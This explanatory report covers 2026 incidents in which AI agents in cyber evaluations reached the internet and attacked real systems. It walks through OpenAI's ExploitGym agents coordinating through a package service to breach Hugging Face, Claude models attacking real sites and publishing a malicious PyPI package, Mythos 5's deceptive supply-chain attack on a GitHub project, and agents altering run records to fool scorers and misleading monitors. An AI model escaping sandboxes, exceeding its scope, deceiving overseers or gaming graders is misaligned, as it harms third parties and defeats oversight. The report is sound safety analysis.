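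Anthropic moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It is also asking its unreleased models to break out of the virtual machine software so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. In August 2026, the company reported a search of transcripts from recent internal tests of unreleased models. Among the runs inside its own sandbox tooling, it found none in which a model had broken the sandbox boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It found that models had used various misconfigurations, but none of these had compromised systems outside the sandbox.

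This is evidence that wrong settings are more common than broken barriers, at least in Anthropic's tests. It is weaker evidence that the barriers would hold under attack, because the automated monitors that did the search could have missed something, and because a model with an easier route to its goal has little reason to attack the sandbox. The Mythos Preview case shows what a model can do when its goal is to escape.

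### Whether anyone can certify a sandbox

The purpose of a hacking test is to measure a model's hacking ability, so the sandbox has to be built before anyone knows how strong it must be. Results from earlier models provide an estimate, but a poor one when the new model is much better at hacking.

A short trial of the new model improves the estimate only a little. Anthropic had several teams assess Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it as an agent. The teams found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most concerning behaviour appeared later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic said afterwards that the trial had not put enough pressure on the model in long sessions, where the company was most worried about failures.

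A more direct approach is to have the model attack the sandbox before the real test. Anthropic asks its outside testers to have the model study the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. The model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds, people watch closely, and there is no internet access. Ideally, this all happens inside a second sandbox. The outer sandbox has to hold too, but it doesn't have to support a realistic test. It therefore has fewer ways out, because it can omit the package service and web access that make the inner one hard to secure.

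If the model escapes, the tester has found a flaw to repair, but she learns less if it doesn't. Marchand and colleagues caution that a failure to escape within one computing budget does not rule out a vulnerability. AISI notes that a model could also deliberately underperform if it recognises a test, and a request to attack its own sandbox is easy to recognise as one.

Formal verification, which means mathematically proving that software has a stated property, avoids some of these problems. A proof that a certain error can't occur holds however capable the model is. In *Mythos and the Unverified Cage*, Blain (2026) argues that developers should verify their sandbox code before putting a model inside. Blain works for a company that sells such verification, and the paper's demonstrations concern particular arithmetic errors in other software. Blain also acknowledges that the proofs cover simplified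 extracts and may miss effects of the surrounding program or of the compiler, which turns source code into a working program.

More complete proofs would still depend on an accurate description of the system. For example, they could show that the hypervisor keeps two virtual machines apart without showing whether someone had connected one of them to a package service with internet access. A proof about arithmetic would not have prevented the o1 case, which involved a wrong setting, or the early notes between OpenAI's agents, which involved a shared login.

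A sandbox with several independent barriers relies less on any one proof or trial. OpenAI concluded from its incident that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". Suppose a model has a 1% chance of defeating each of two barriers in a run. If the chances are independent, it will defeat both in one run out of 10,000 on average. Over 5,000 runs, it still has about a 39% chance of doing so at least once. A stolen administrator login that opens both barriers would raise that chance much further. Nobody knows the true chances for a new model, so this calculation can help people design a sandbox but can't certify that the sandbox is secure.

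A tester could still certify more narrowly that a particular configuration, with a complete list of reachable services, withstood attacks by named models under stated limits. The certificate would have to expire when the configuration changed. OpenAI warns that several small, seemingly unrelated changes can combine to open a gap over days or weeks, and it is developing ways for its own models to test its environments continuously. The certificate also wouldn't cover a more capable model. Before testing one, the tester should assume that it might escape the inner sandbox and check what it could reach from there.

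## The OpenAI test whose agents broke into Hugging Face

In OpenAI's July 2026 hacking test, agents that had reached the internet through the package service broke into the live systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had seen much of the same behaviour in the two months before.

### The benchmark and its one connection

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark that Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built from 898 real security flaws. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's JavaScript engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each task, the agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must use these to write an exploit, an attack that runs unauthorized code on a separate target machine, and prove that it works by retrieving a flag stored there.

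In the published benchmark, an agent succeeds only if it captures the flag by using the assigned flaw. Because agents often find an easier way in, a second AI agent reads the record of the run and judges whether the first one used that flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags within the two-hour limit but used the assigned flaw for only 120 of them. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 and used the assigned flaw for 157.

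Wang and colleagues ran the models with their safety filters off. When they turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards any exploit. They also warned that some flaws might be impossible to exploit, since some tasks had no known solution.

OpenAI turned its filters off too. It tested two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which was public, and a research model of similar size that it never meant to release. It had trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a review by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. Each agent was supposed to work alone.

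All the agents could install software through the same package service, which was OpenAI's internal copy of Artifactory, a product of the company JFrog.

### Two months of warnings

The first warnings came from training runs. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that needed files in Google Drive, which the agent could not open without internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to make the package service fetch the files. It failed, but left a file of its own on the service. Four days later, an agent in another run needed a missing file and left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own.

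By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the package service, partly by using information in the notes. An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden access at about that time. Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated run, which had permission to use the web, found Hugging Face login tokens that users had accidentally made public. They used the tokens to create a repository and set up a relay for web traffic. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this episode to the July break-in, but the episode showed that agents would use strangers' accounts.

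On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service. They created their own accounts and, over the following week, ran commands on the service. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

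The agents' heavy use brought the service down on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and took the service offline. They blocked the known route to administrator rights, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to JFrog. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. One team had seen the message board in late May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response, who needed this information to judge whether a restart was safe, did not know about the board or understand its significance.

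The repair also fixed only the service. Rebuilding the service erased the agents' messages, but the research model had trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet route were available. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure had increased during one of the model's training runs, and that the training had rewarded some of them. The model therefore probably began the July test inclined to look for such routes.

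### From a request for help to an attack

The new runs began on the evening of 7 July. About three hours later, an agent reached a public website through the rebuilt package service.

Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help on the service. Other agents found it and replied, and within three hours 53 of them had posted more than 1,000 messages. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports that the agents developed a cheat for the whole benchmark in less than four hours. It let them calculate the correct flag for any task without attacking the target.

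The cheat would have earned the agents full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag and used no judge. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to reject flags obtained the wrong way, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to fool one.

On 9 July, agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, which rents out computing power. The application gave them a more convenient base on the internet than the package service. Modal's chief technology officer told Axios that the customer had left the application open, so anyone on the internet could run code in it.

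The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. Early on 11 July, the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose confidential files, including credentials for the company's live systems. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one worker, a program that processes users' datasets, to having administrator-level access in several groups of machines.

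Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack. It slowed early on 12 July, when many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### What the agents reached

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production workers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They obtained some internal data and credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and messaging platform. They also copied a 731-megabyte private file belonging to CyberGym, a similar benchmark, from a user's account. On 13 July, agents modified a private repository and proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, but the change never reached the live product.

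The agents also used accounts on other services. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI updated its public description of the incident to report limited use of four of them. OpenAI's technical report describes one, on an unnamed storage platform, at length. The user's login details were already public, and from 9 to 13 July agents used the account to store attack tools and stolen credentials. OpenAI found no sign that they had affected the platform beyond that account. Modal likewise said that the agents had compromised only its customer's application, not its own platform.

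The agents' last target was OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, they gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and login tokens. This activity, not the break-in at Hugging Face, set off the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. Hugging Face had shut the agents out six days earlier. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and informed Hugging Face. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

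METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that was running without its usual safeguards. The GPT-5.6 agents ran code on one Hugging Face worker and copied some private data into a public dataset. At least one used a stolen credential that it had found on the message board. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. This statement does not cover GPT-5.6, which was already public.

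### The outside investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

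The 1,200 were a small minority of the agents in the test. But among the 533 active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly took part. Agents often recognised in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. In rare cases, agents limited what they did for ethical reasons. One decided not to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a person, and none that had tried to.

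The message board let the agents achieve more than they could have separately. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group. The agent that started the board passed its findings to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, so a limit on one agent's run did not limit the project it was working on. METR thinks a single agent of similar ability could not have achieved some of the results, even in a very long run, but did not test this.

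Many agents also tried to alter the records of their own runs to deceive the scorer, with some small-scale success.

On the investigators' first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and then another 200. They later found that these covered only a minority of the activity and asked for more data. OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much larger set, which brought the total to about 1,300. They could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in the set, so it is unlikely that they missed a large part of the activity on the main board.

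OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI's limits excluded the training runs in May, the later attack on its own systems and whether the company had responded well. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

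The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It made mistakes, some of which they did not notice for some time. It was also one of the two models under investigation, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The message count is fairly reliable because it rests largely on simple text searches. The estimate of 700 attackers and the findings about the agents' reasoning depend more on the model's judgement.

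### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Early accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal answers. On 22 July, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote that the model had broken into Hugging Face "so it could cheat on the test by stealing the answers". A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still emphasised this, calling agents' attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. It treats these attempts as reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

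METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. It had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, and an interest in finding solutions or records of other agents' runs in 89. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

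These percentages are rough because the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. For example, a record of another agent's successful run could contain a working exploit and also show what the scorer had accepted. The sample also leaves out the agents that started the search for Hugging Face credentials two days earlier, so it is better evidence of why the attack grew than of how it began.

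The order of events supports METR, though. The agents could calculate the flags before they attacked Hugging Face, and many were confident that their own tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. OpenAI likewise reports that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag, because of what they believed about the scorer.

If agents are only looking for answers, testers can reduce the temptation to cheat by keeping answers out of reach. That would not have been enough here, because the agents were also trying to make a false solution look genuine. OpenAI could have told them that it checked only the flag, but then they would have known that their cheat worked.

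### What the package service contributed

The package service allowed agents in separate sandboxes to come into contact. METR understands that the service was not designed to keep its users' activity separate, so the agents could see traces of one another's work before any of them tried to communicate.

It also gave them their first route to the internet. An agent reached a public website on 8 July, a day before any agent in these runs was recorded taking control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. This route was indirect access through a service that OpenAI had chosen to provide, so a stronger virtual machine would not have closed it. Agents did also break out of their sandboxes, but the common description of the July test as a sandbox escape leaves out this first route.

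The service did not create the weaknesses that the agents found outside. Users had exposed their Hugging Face credentials, a Modal customer had left an application open, and Hugging Face's own software had previously unknown flaws. Any agent with an internet connection could have found these weaknesses, including one whose testers had deliberately given it live access.

The missing safeguards probably mattered a great deal too. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked infrastructure outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by more than 99% when the models ran with the instructions and scaffolding of Codex, OpenAI's public coding product. Those instructions tell a model to stay within bounds, and OpenAI had given its research models much simpler ones.

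The connection also did not give the agents a reason to misuse it. Tens of thousands of agents could use the same package service, but most never joined the message board. Those that did mainly discussed tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

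## Tests wrongly believed to be offline

Several tests that the security firm Irregular built for AI developers were connected to the internet, and neither Irregular nor the developers knew it. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the agents in these tests did not have to find a way online. From January 2026 on, they attacked real organisations, and nobody running the tests noticed until July.

### How the connection went unnoticed

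Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a developer releases a model, and has 48 to 72 hours to run them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one of the firm's most sophisticated sets of exercises, which tests whether a model can carry out a whole hacking campaign by itself. In one exercise, the model had to help a malicious employee of an invented company get sensitive data out of the company's main database.

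Irregular says such exercises sometimes need controlled internet access. Anthropic expected its tests to have none, and blames the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. The source also said that the evaluations were typically connected to the internet and that it was unclear how each side expected them to run. But Irregular told the Wall Street Journal that a Google model in one of these tests was not supposed to have internet access. It is unclear from the public accounts who was responsible for closing the connection.

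An open connection is easy to overlook because an agent that stays inside the simulated network gets the same score whether or not the network has a way out. According to Irregular, the vast majority of runs stayed inside, and the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. For most evaluations, Anthropic had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards, and a sample would probably miss something that rare.

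### The four Claude incidents

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth on 9 September. All four happened during capture-the-flag tasks with fictional targets. Anthropic told Claude in each prompt that it had no internet access, and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to make clear that, according to Anthropic, the models had not escaped.

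The incident with the most serious effects involved Claude Opus 4.7. The test's fictional company had the same name as a real website, and the agent's container had a direct internet connection. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it. It took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

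Claude Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found inside the exercise. It then spent most of its roughly 1,900 actions trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. At one point it tried to get money for a phone number it needed to open an account. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security vendors that scan new packages. One vendor's scanner leaked credentials, which Claude used to enter the vendor's live database.

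An internal research model could reach the internet only through the machines it was supposed to attack. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working. While searching for the target, the model scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It downloaded files and installed a remote-control script there, but stopped when it identified the company as real. Anthropic first wrote that the model had penetrated several neighbouring systems, then corrected this to one.

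The fourth incident, which was the earliest, took place in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after being unable to abort its task. Anthropic has published few details, but its preliminary view is that the incident was no more severe than the others. METR is due to investigate all four.

### The same fault at other developers

On 29 July, Irregular notified OpenAI of a very similar case. The prompt again included the false statement that there was no internet access, and the fictional target again shared its name with a real domain. According to OpenAI, its model exploited what appeared to be a basic flaw in the real website, then found and used credentials for operating the site. When OpenAI published its account on 4 August, Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but the audit was still going on.

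Two days later, Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had also exploited an outside system during a test at Irregular. Irregular's spokesperson called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Sabin reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped each time it identified the company as real.

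One supplier's mistake therefore affected tests for four developers. Irregular says models from several customers attacked the same real domain. It argues that this reveals little about any one model, because the site lacked common protections and most leading models could exploit it easily.

Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular's account focuses on the shared name, which explains the attacks by Opus 4.7. But Mythos 5 and the research model reached outsiders without a shared name. A better name would have prevented some of the damage, though the connection would still have been open.

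### How the errors combined

Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. The other mistakes made it more likely that an agent would use the internet connection against a stranger.

The false statement in the prompt gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation. Cyber ranges often include realistic details, so a convincing website was not clear evidence that the agent had left the exercise. Anthropic says a prompt that correctly told Claude it had internet access might have changed its behaviour. The false statement can't fully explain the models' behaviour, though, since Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was a real company.

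The shared name then led some agents to a particular victim when they could not reach their simulated target and found a working website with the same name. Irregular normally checks that an invented name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but the check missed this domain, which was not widely known.

A clear limit on scope might have stopped the agent there. Irregular says the model's instructions included the target's addresses inside the simulated network and did not tell it to attack anything outside. Anthropic says none of its four prompts specified which systems were in scope. Both statements can be true, because a prompt can give an agent an address to start from without forbidding it to look elsewhere when that address stops responding. Anthropic thinks Claude probably would not have gone online at all if the prompt had clearly set out the scope.

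Anthropic had made a claim in its prompt about a network that another company had set up. Anthropic could have tested the network, and either company could have compared the prompt with the network's settings. When two organisations share a test, each can easily assume that the other has made these checks. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, so little else could catch a configuration error.

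### Searching old transcripts

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and found three incidents the next day. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of them, or about 1 in 23,500, led to a break-in.

Anthropic used AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The agents missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found this set, which included the January break-in, in August while collecting material for METR.

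Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed those in a second stage. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described other cases, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had minimal impact and were significantly less severe than the four break-ins.

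A search like this can fail at each stage. Anthropic missed the January case because nobody had included its transcript in the search. A wider scan can also miss a run at its first stage if the run contains none of the expected signs. For example, if an agent gets online through another machine, its transcript might contain only that machine's internal address.

The model that reads the flagged transcripts can also be misled. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's written reasoning described the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The wider scan did find this incident, so its reviewer did better in that case. But a transcript mainly records the agent's actions and the replies it received, and may not show how those actions affected people. Anthropic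 suggests this is one reason its monitor had trouble with the research model's attack.

Irregular also says that logs of a hacking test are hard to review because they are full of attacks that the tester asked for, and ordinary security tools flag most of them. The reviewer has to pick out the few that hit the wrong target, which requires knowing how each exercise was supposed to work.

The wide scan found all four known incidents, which is somewhat reassuring, but four is a small number. A scan with a 50% chance of catching each incident would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. On 31 August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised more detail. To judge such a result, readers need to know which runs the scan covered, how many of those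 had a connection, and whether the method could find a known case.

### Checks before a run

Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment can contact nothing except the model's own interface. The published guidance and the incidents suggest several specific checks:

- **Agree on the set-up.** Irregular plans to document each exercise's settings and assumptions with its customers. The record should state whether the test is meant to be online and name the person who will confirm it.
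- **Try every way out.** Loading a web page from the agent's own machine would have revealed the open connection in the Opus 4.7 tests. It might not have revealed the other two routes, so testers should repeat the attempt from the target machines and with any credentials in the exercise.
- **Search for the invented names again.** Irregular recommends doing this before each run, because somebody may register a matching domain after the exercise is finished.
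- **Confirm that the agent can complete the task.** Anthropic warns that agents often look for other routes when a target is offline. The target therefore has to stay available for the whole run.
- **Have the model attack the sandbox first.** Anthropic recommends doing this at length, because an evaluation can involve thousands of runs.

The attack on the sandbox takes longer, but a script could repeat the network and name checks in minutes, so even an evaluator with only two or three days could run them.

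### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose a tester runs an agent 300 times in a sandbox and it never reaches anything outside. If the runs are independent and each has the same chance *p* of reaching something outside, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This is about 4.9% when *p* is 1%, and lower when *p* is higher. At 95% confidence, the tester can therefore rule out rates of 1% or more, but not rates slightly below 1%.

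Even after 300 clean trials, the failure rate could be just below 1%, which would produce nearly 100 failures on average in an evaluation of 10,000 runs. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the trials can't establish that. In general, *n* clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 3 divided by *n*. Lowering that limit to one expected failure in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 clean trials.

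The failures in Anthropic's first search occurred at a rate of 6 in 141,006, so a tester running 300 trials would have only about a 1.3% chance of seeing a break-in. Running trials is therefore a poor way to discover an open connection. A tester can find a direct connection by trying once to load an outside page, even if an agent would never have used it.

Real runs are also not independent, so even the 1% limit may be too low. Runs of the same exercise share its faults, and four of the six runs in Anthropic's first search attacked the same company. If the 300 trials were 30 runs of each of ten exercises, and a fault in an exercise made all 30 of its runs fail, the tester would have only ten independent results. The same calculation would then give a limit of about 26%.

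When agents can communicate, as OpenAI's did, their failures also depend on each other, because one agent's discovery can lead many others to fail. Conditions can also change between the trial and the evaluation, for example if a target shuts down or somebody registers a matching domain. Short trials are especially unreliable because most of the failures at Irregular came only after hundreds of steps.

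## Tests given the live internet on purpose

Unlike the developers that used Irregular, AISI knew that its agents were online. Starting on 25 July 2026, it ran seven models on an established cyber range and a new one to compare the two ranges. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Open access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

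The prompt named several systems as out of scope, and OpenAI says AISI also meant everything outside the simulated networks to be off limits. But AISI did not tell the agents to use the internet connection only for downloads, or to leave real people alone. AISI says it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

By the time AISI stopped the tests on 28 July, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Most of these actions were part of one long effort by a single agent running Claude Mythos 5.

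### The attempt on an open-source project

That agent attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that the real target might install. It searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for words related to the exercise, found a public project, and mistook it for part of the range. The agent researched the project's maintainers, then proposed a change containing malicious code. It created fake accounts to endorse the change, wrote to the maintainers under false names, and planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read them.

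When someone publicly warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to post a supportive review. Willison (2026) reproduces part of AISI's technical report, including a summary of the model's reasoning. The agent planned to delay the review "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI's timeline of the run covers 34.5 hours.

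Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports that the maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. The agent briefly gained access to that environment but could do little damage there. Meanwhile, the agent's use of an anonymity network had triggered a general security alert at AISI, and staff ended the runs.

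AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had contacted. But it also said the margin between failure and success had sometimes been narrow and had depended on people being careful rather than on a technical barrier.

### Rates by model

AISI published enough figures to work out how often each model went out of scope.

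| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 10% to 36% for Mythos 5 and about 0.1% to 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two models with the same true rate would produce a gap at least this large, in this direction, about 2% of the time. So Mythos 5 probably did go out of scope more often in this test, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

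The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to work with other agents on the challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. According to OpenAI, in GPT-5.6 Sol's one counted run, the model reused a GitHub login token that another developer's agent had left in public. It also registered accounts with outside services. Its other unsanctioned action was to put a server holding attack files on the public internet. The server did not work as intended, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted it.

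These rates don't carry over to ordinary use. Ordinary users don't ask a model to break into three networks with its cyber classifiers off, and faults in some of AISI's prompts made the task look impossible without going out of scope. The 21% rate is also per run, and a run could last more than a day, so it doesn't directly measure the chance of misconduct in a short conversation. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

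Even among hacking tests, the rate of unsanctioned actions depends heavily on the set-up. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an AISI follow-up with 100 simulated scenarios, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts to solve a hacking challenge. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Both figures are more than twice the July rates, even though they count only this one serious kind of action and the July rates count any unsanctioned action.

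The follow-up also shows how quickly such figures go out of date. Mythos 5.1, the next version of the same model, attempted delivery in 0.3% of runs. GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model than GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 32%. The newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that their behavior was being tested, which may partly explain their low rates.

### Whether AISI needed an open connection

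Willison was surprised that AISI had run these agents without network restrictions. Given that the classifiers were also off, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. AISI argues that unrestricted access made the tests realistic, although it says it was already using finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

The connection allowed more than its stated purpose required. An agent can find and download a tool without opening an account, posting a review or emailing a stranger, and OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were not needed to complete the task. AISI could have allowed downloads from chosen sites while blocking new accounts, posts and messages. An agent could still have sent information out by hiding it in an ordinary page request, but these limits would have made it harder to create the fake reviewers and send the emails.

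Clearer instructions would probably have helped, but they are a weak substitute for such a barrier. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change, with another program simulating the internet's replies. They edited the model's working notes, adding up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 attempts. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25. A model might follow a prompt more reliably than a line in its notes, but a 12% failure rate is high for an instruction that protects a stranger. AISI (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

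AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most evaluation work, with tighter controls on internet access.

In the meantime, AISI had found a way to study the same misconduct without live access. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes a test, done before the model's release, in which language models simulated the whole exercise, including the outside world, so no action reached a real person. But the test was less realistic than one with live access. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated, and it might have behaved differently with a real connection. For most of the other models they tested, the figure was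 below 10%. If later models recognise simulations as readily, testers will have a stronger reason to want live access for the models that are most dangerous to connect.

### Ordinary tasks on real websites

A hacking test with its filters off is an extreme case, but agents have also caused trouble on the live internet with mundane tasks. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published examples from its evaluations and from its own staff's use of Claude. It sorted them into four categories:

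- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using outside services to get around limits on the tool that fetches web pages for Claude

Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly because naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. It notified each affected government agency and briefed the White House.

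In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026), this happened on 18 July, while the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described the murder and had a form for sending information to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's message, in which it wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

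A spam filter caught an AI model's false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia homicide before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). The police learned of the tip more than two months later and called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. No rule covered forms in general. A false tip in a murder case is arguably destructive, but Claude had to judge that itself. The task also made false content likely, because an agent that has to invent and carry out a task on a page with a tip form has no real tip to submit.

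None of this required hacking skill. Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line of models, and it filled in a public form as intended, so a filter against cyberattacks would have had nothing to block. A tester who judges the danger of live access by a model's hacking ability would have rated this test safe.

A filter like ClawBench's would not have worked here, because testers have to mark the request to block before each task, and they can't do that for random pages. Blocking every form submission would have stopped the tip, but it is a cruder method and would have broken some search boxes. Using saved copies of the pages would also have stopped the tip, but would have made the test somewhat less realistic.

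Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic said the suspension would last until it had confirmed that its monitoring could "reliably catch behaviors like these". It is unclear whether Anthropic has since restored access.

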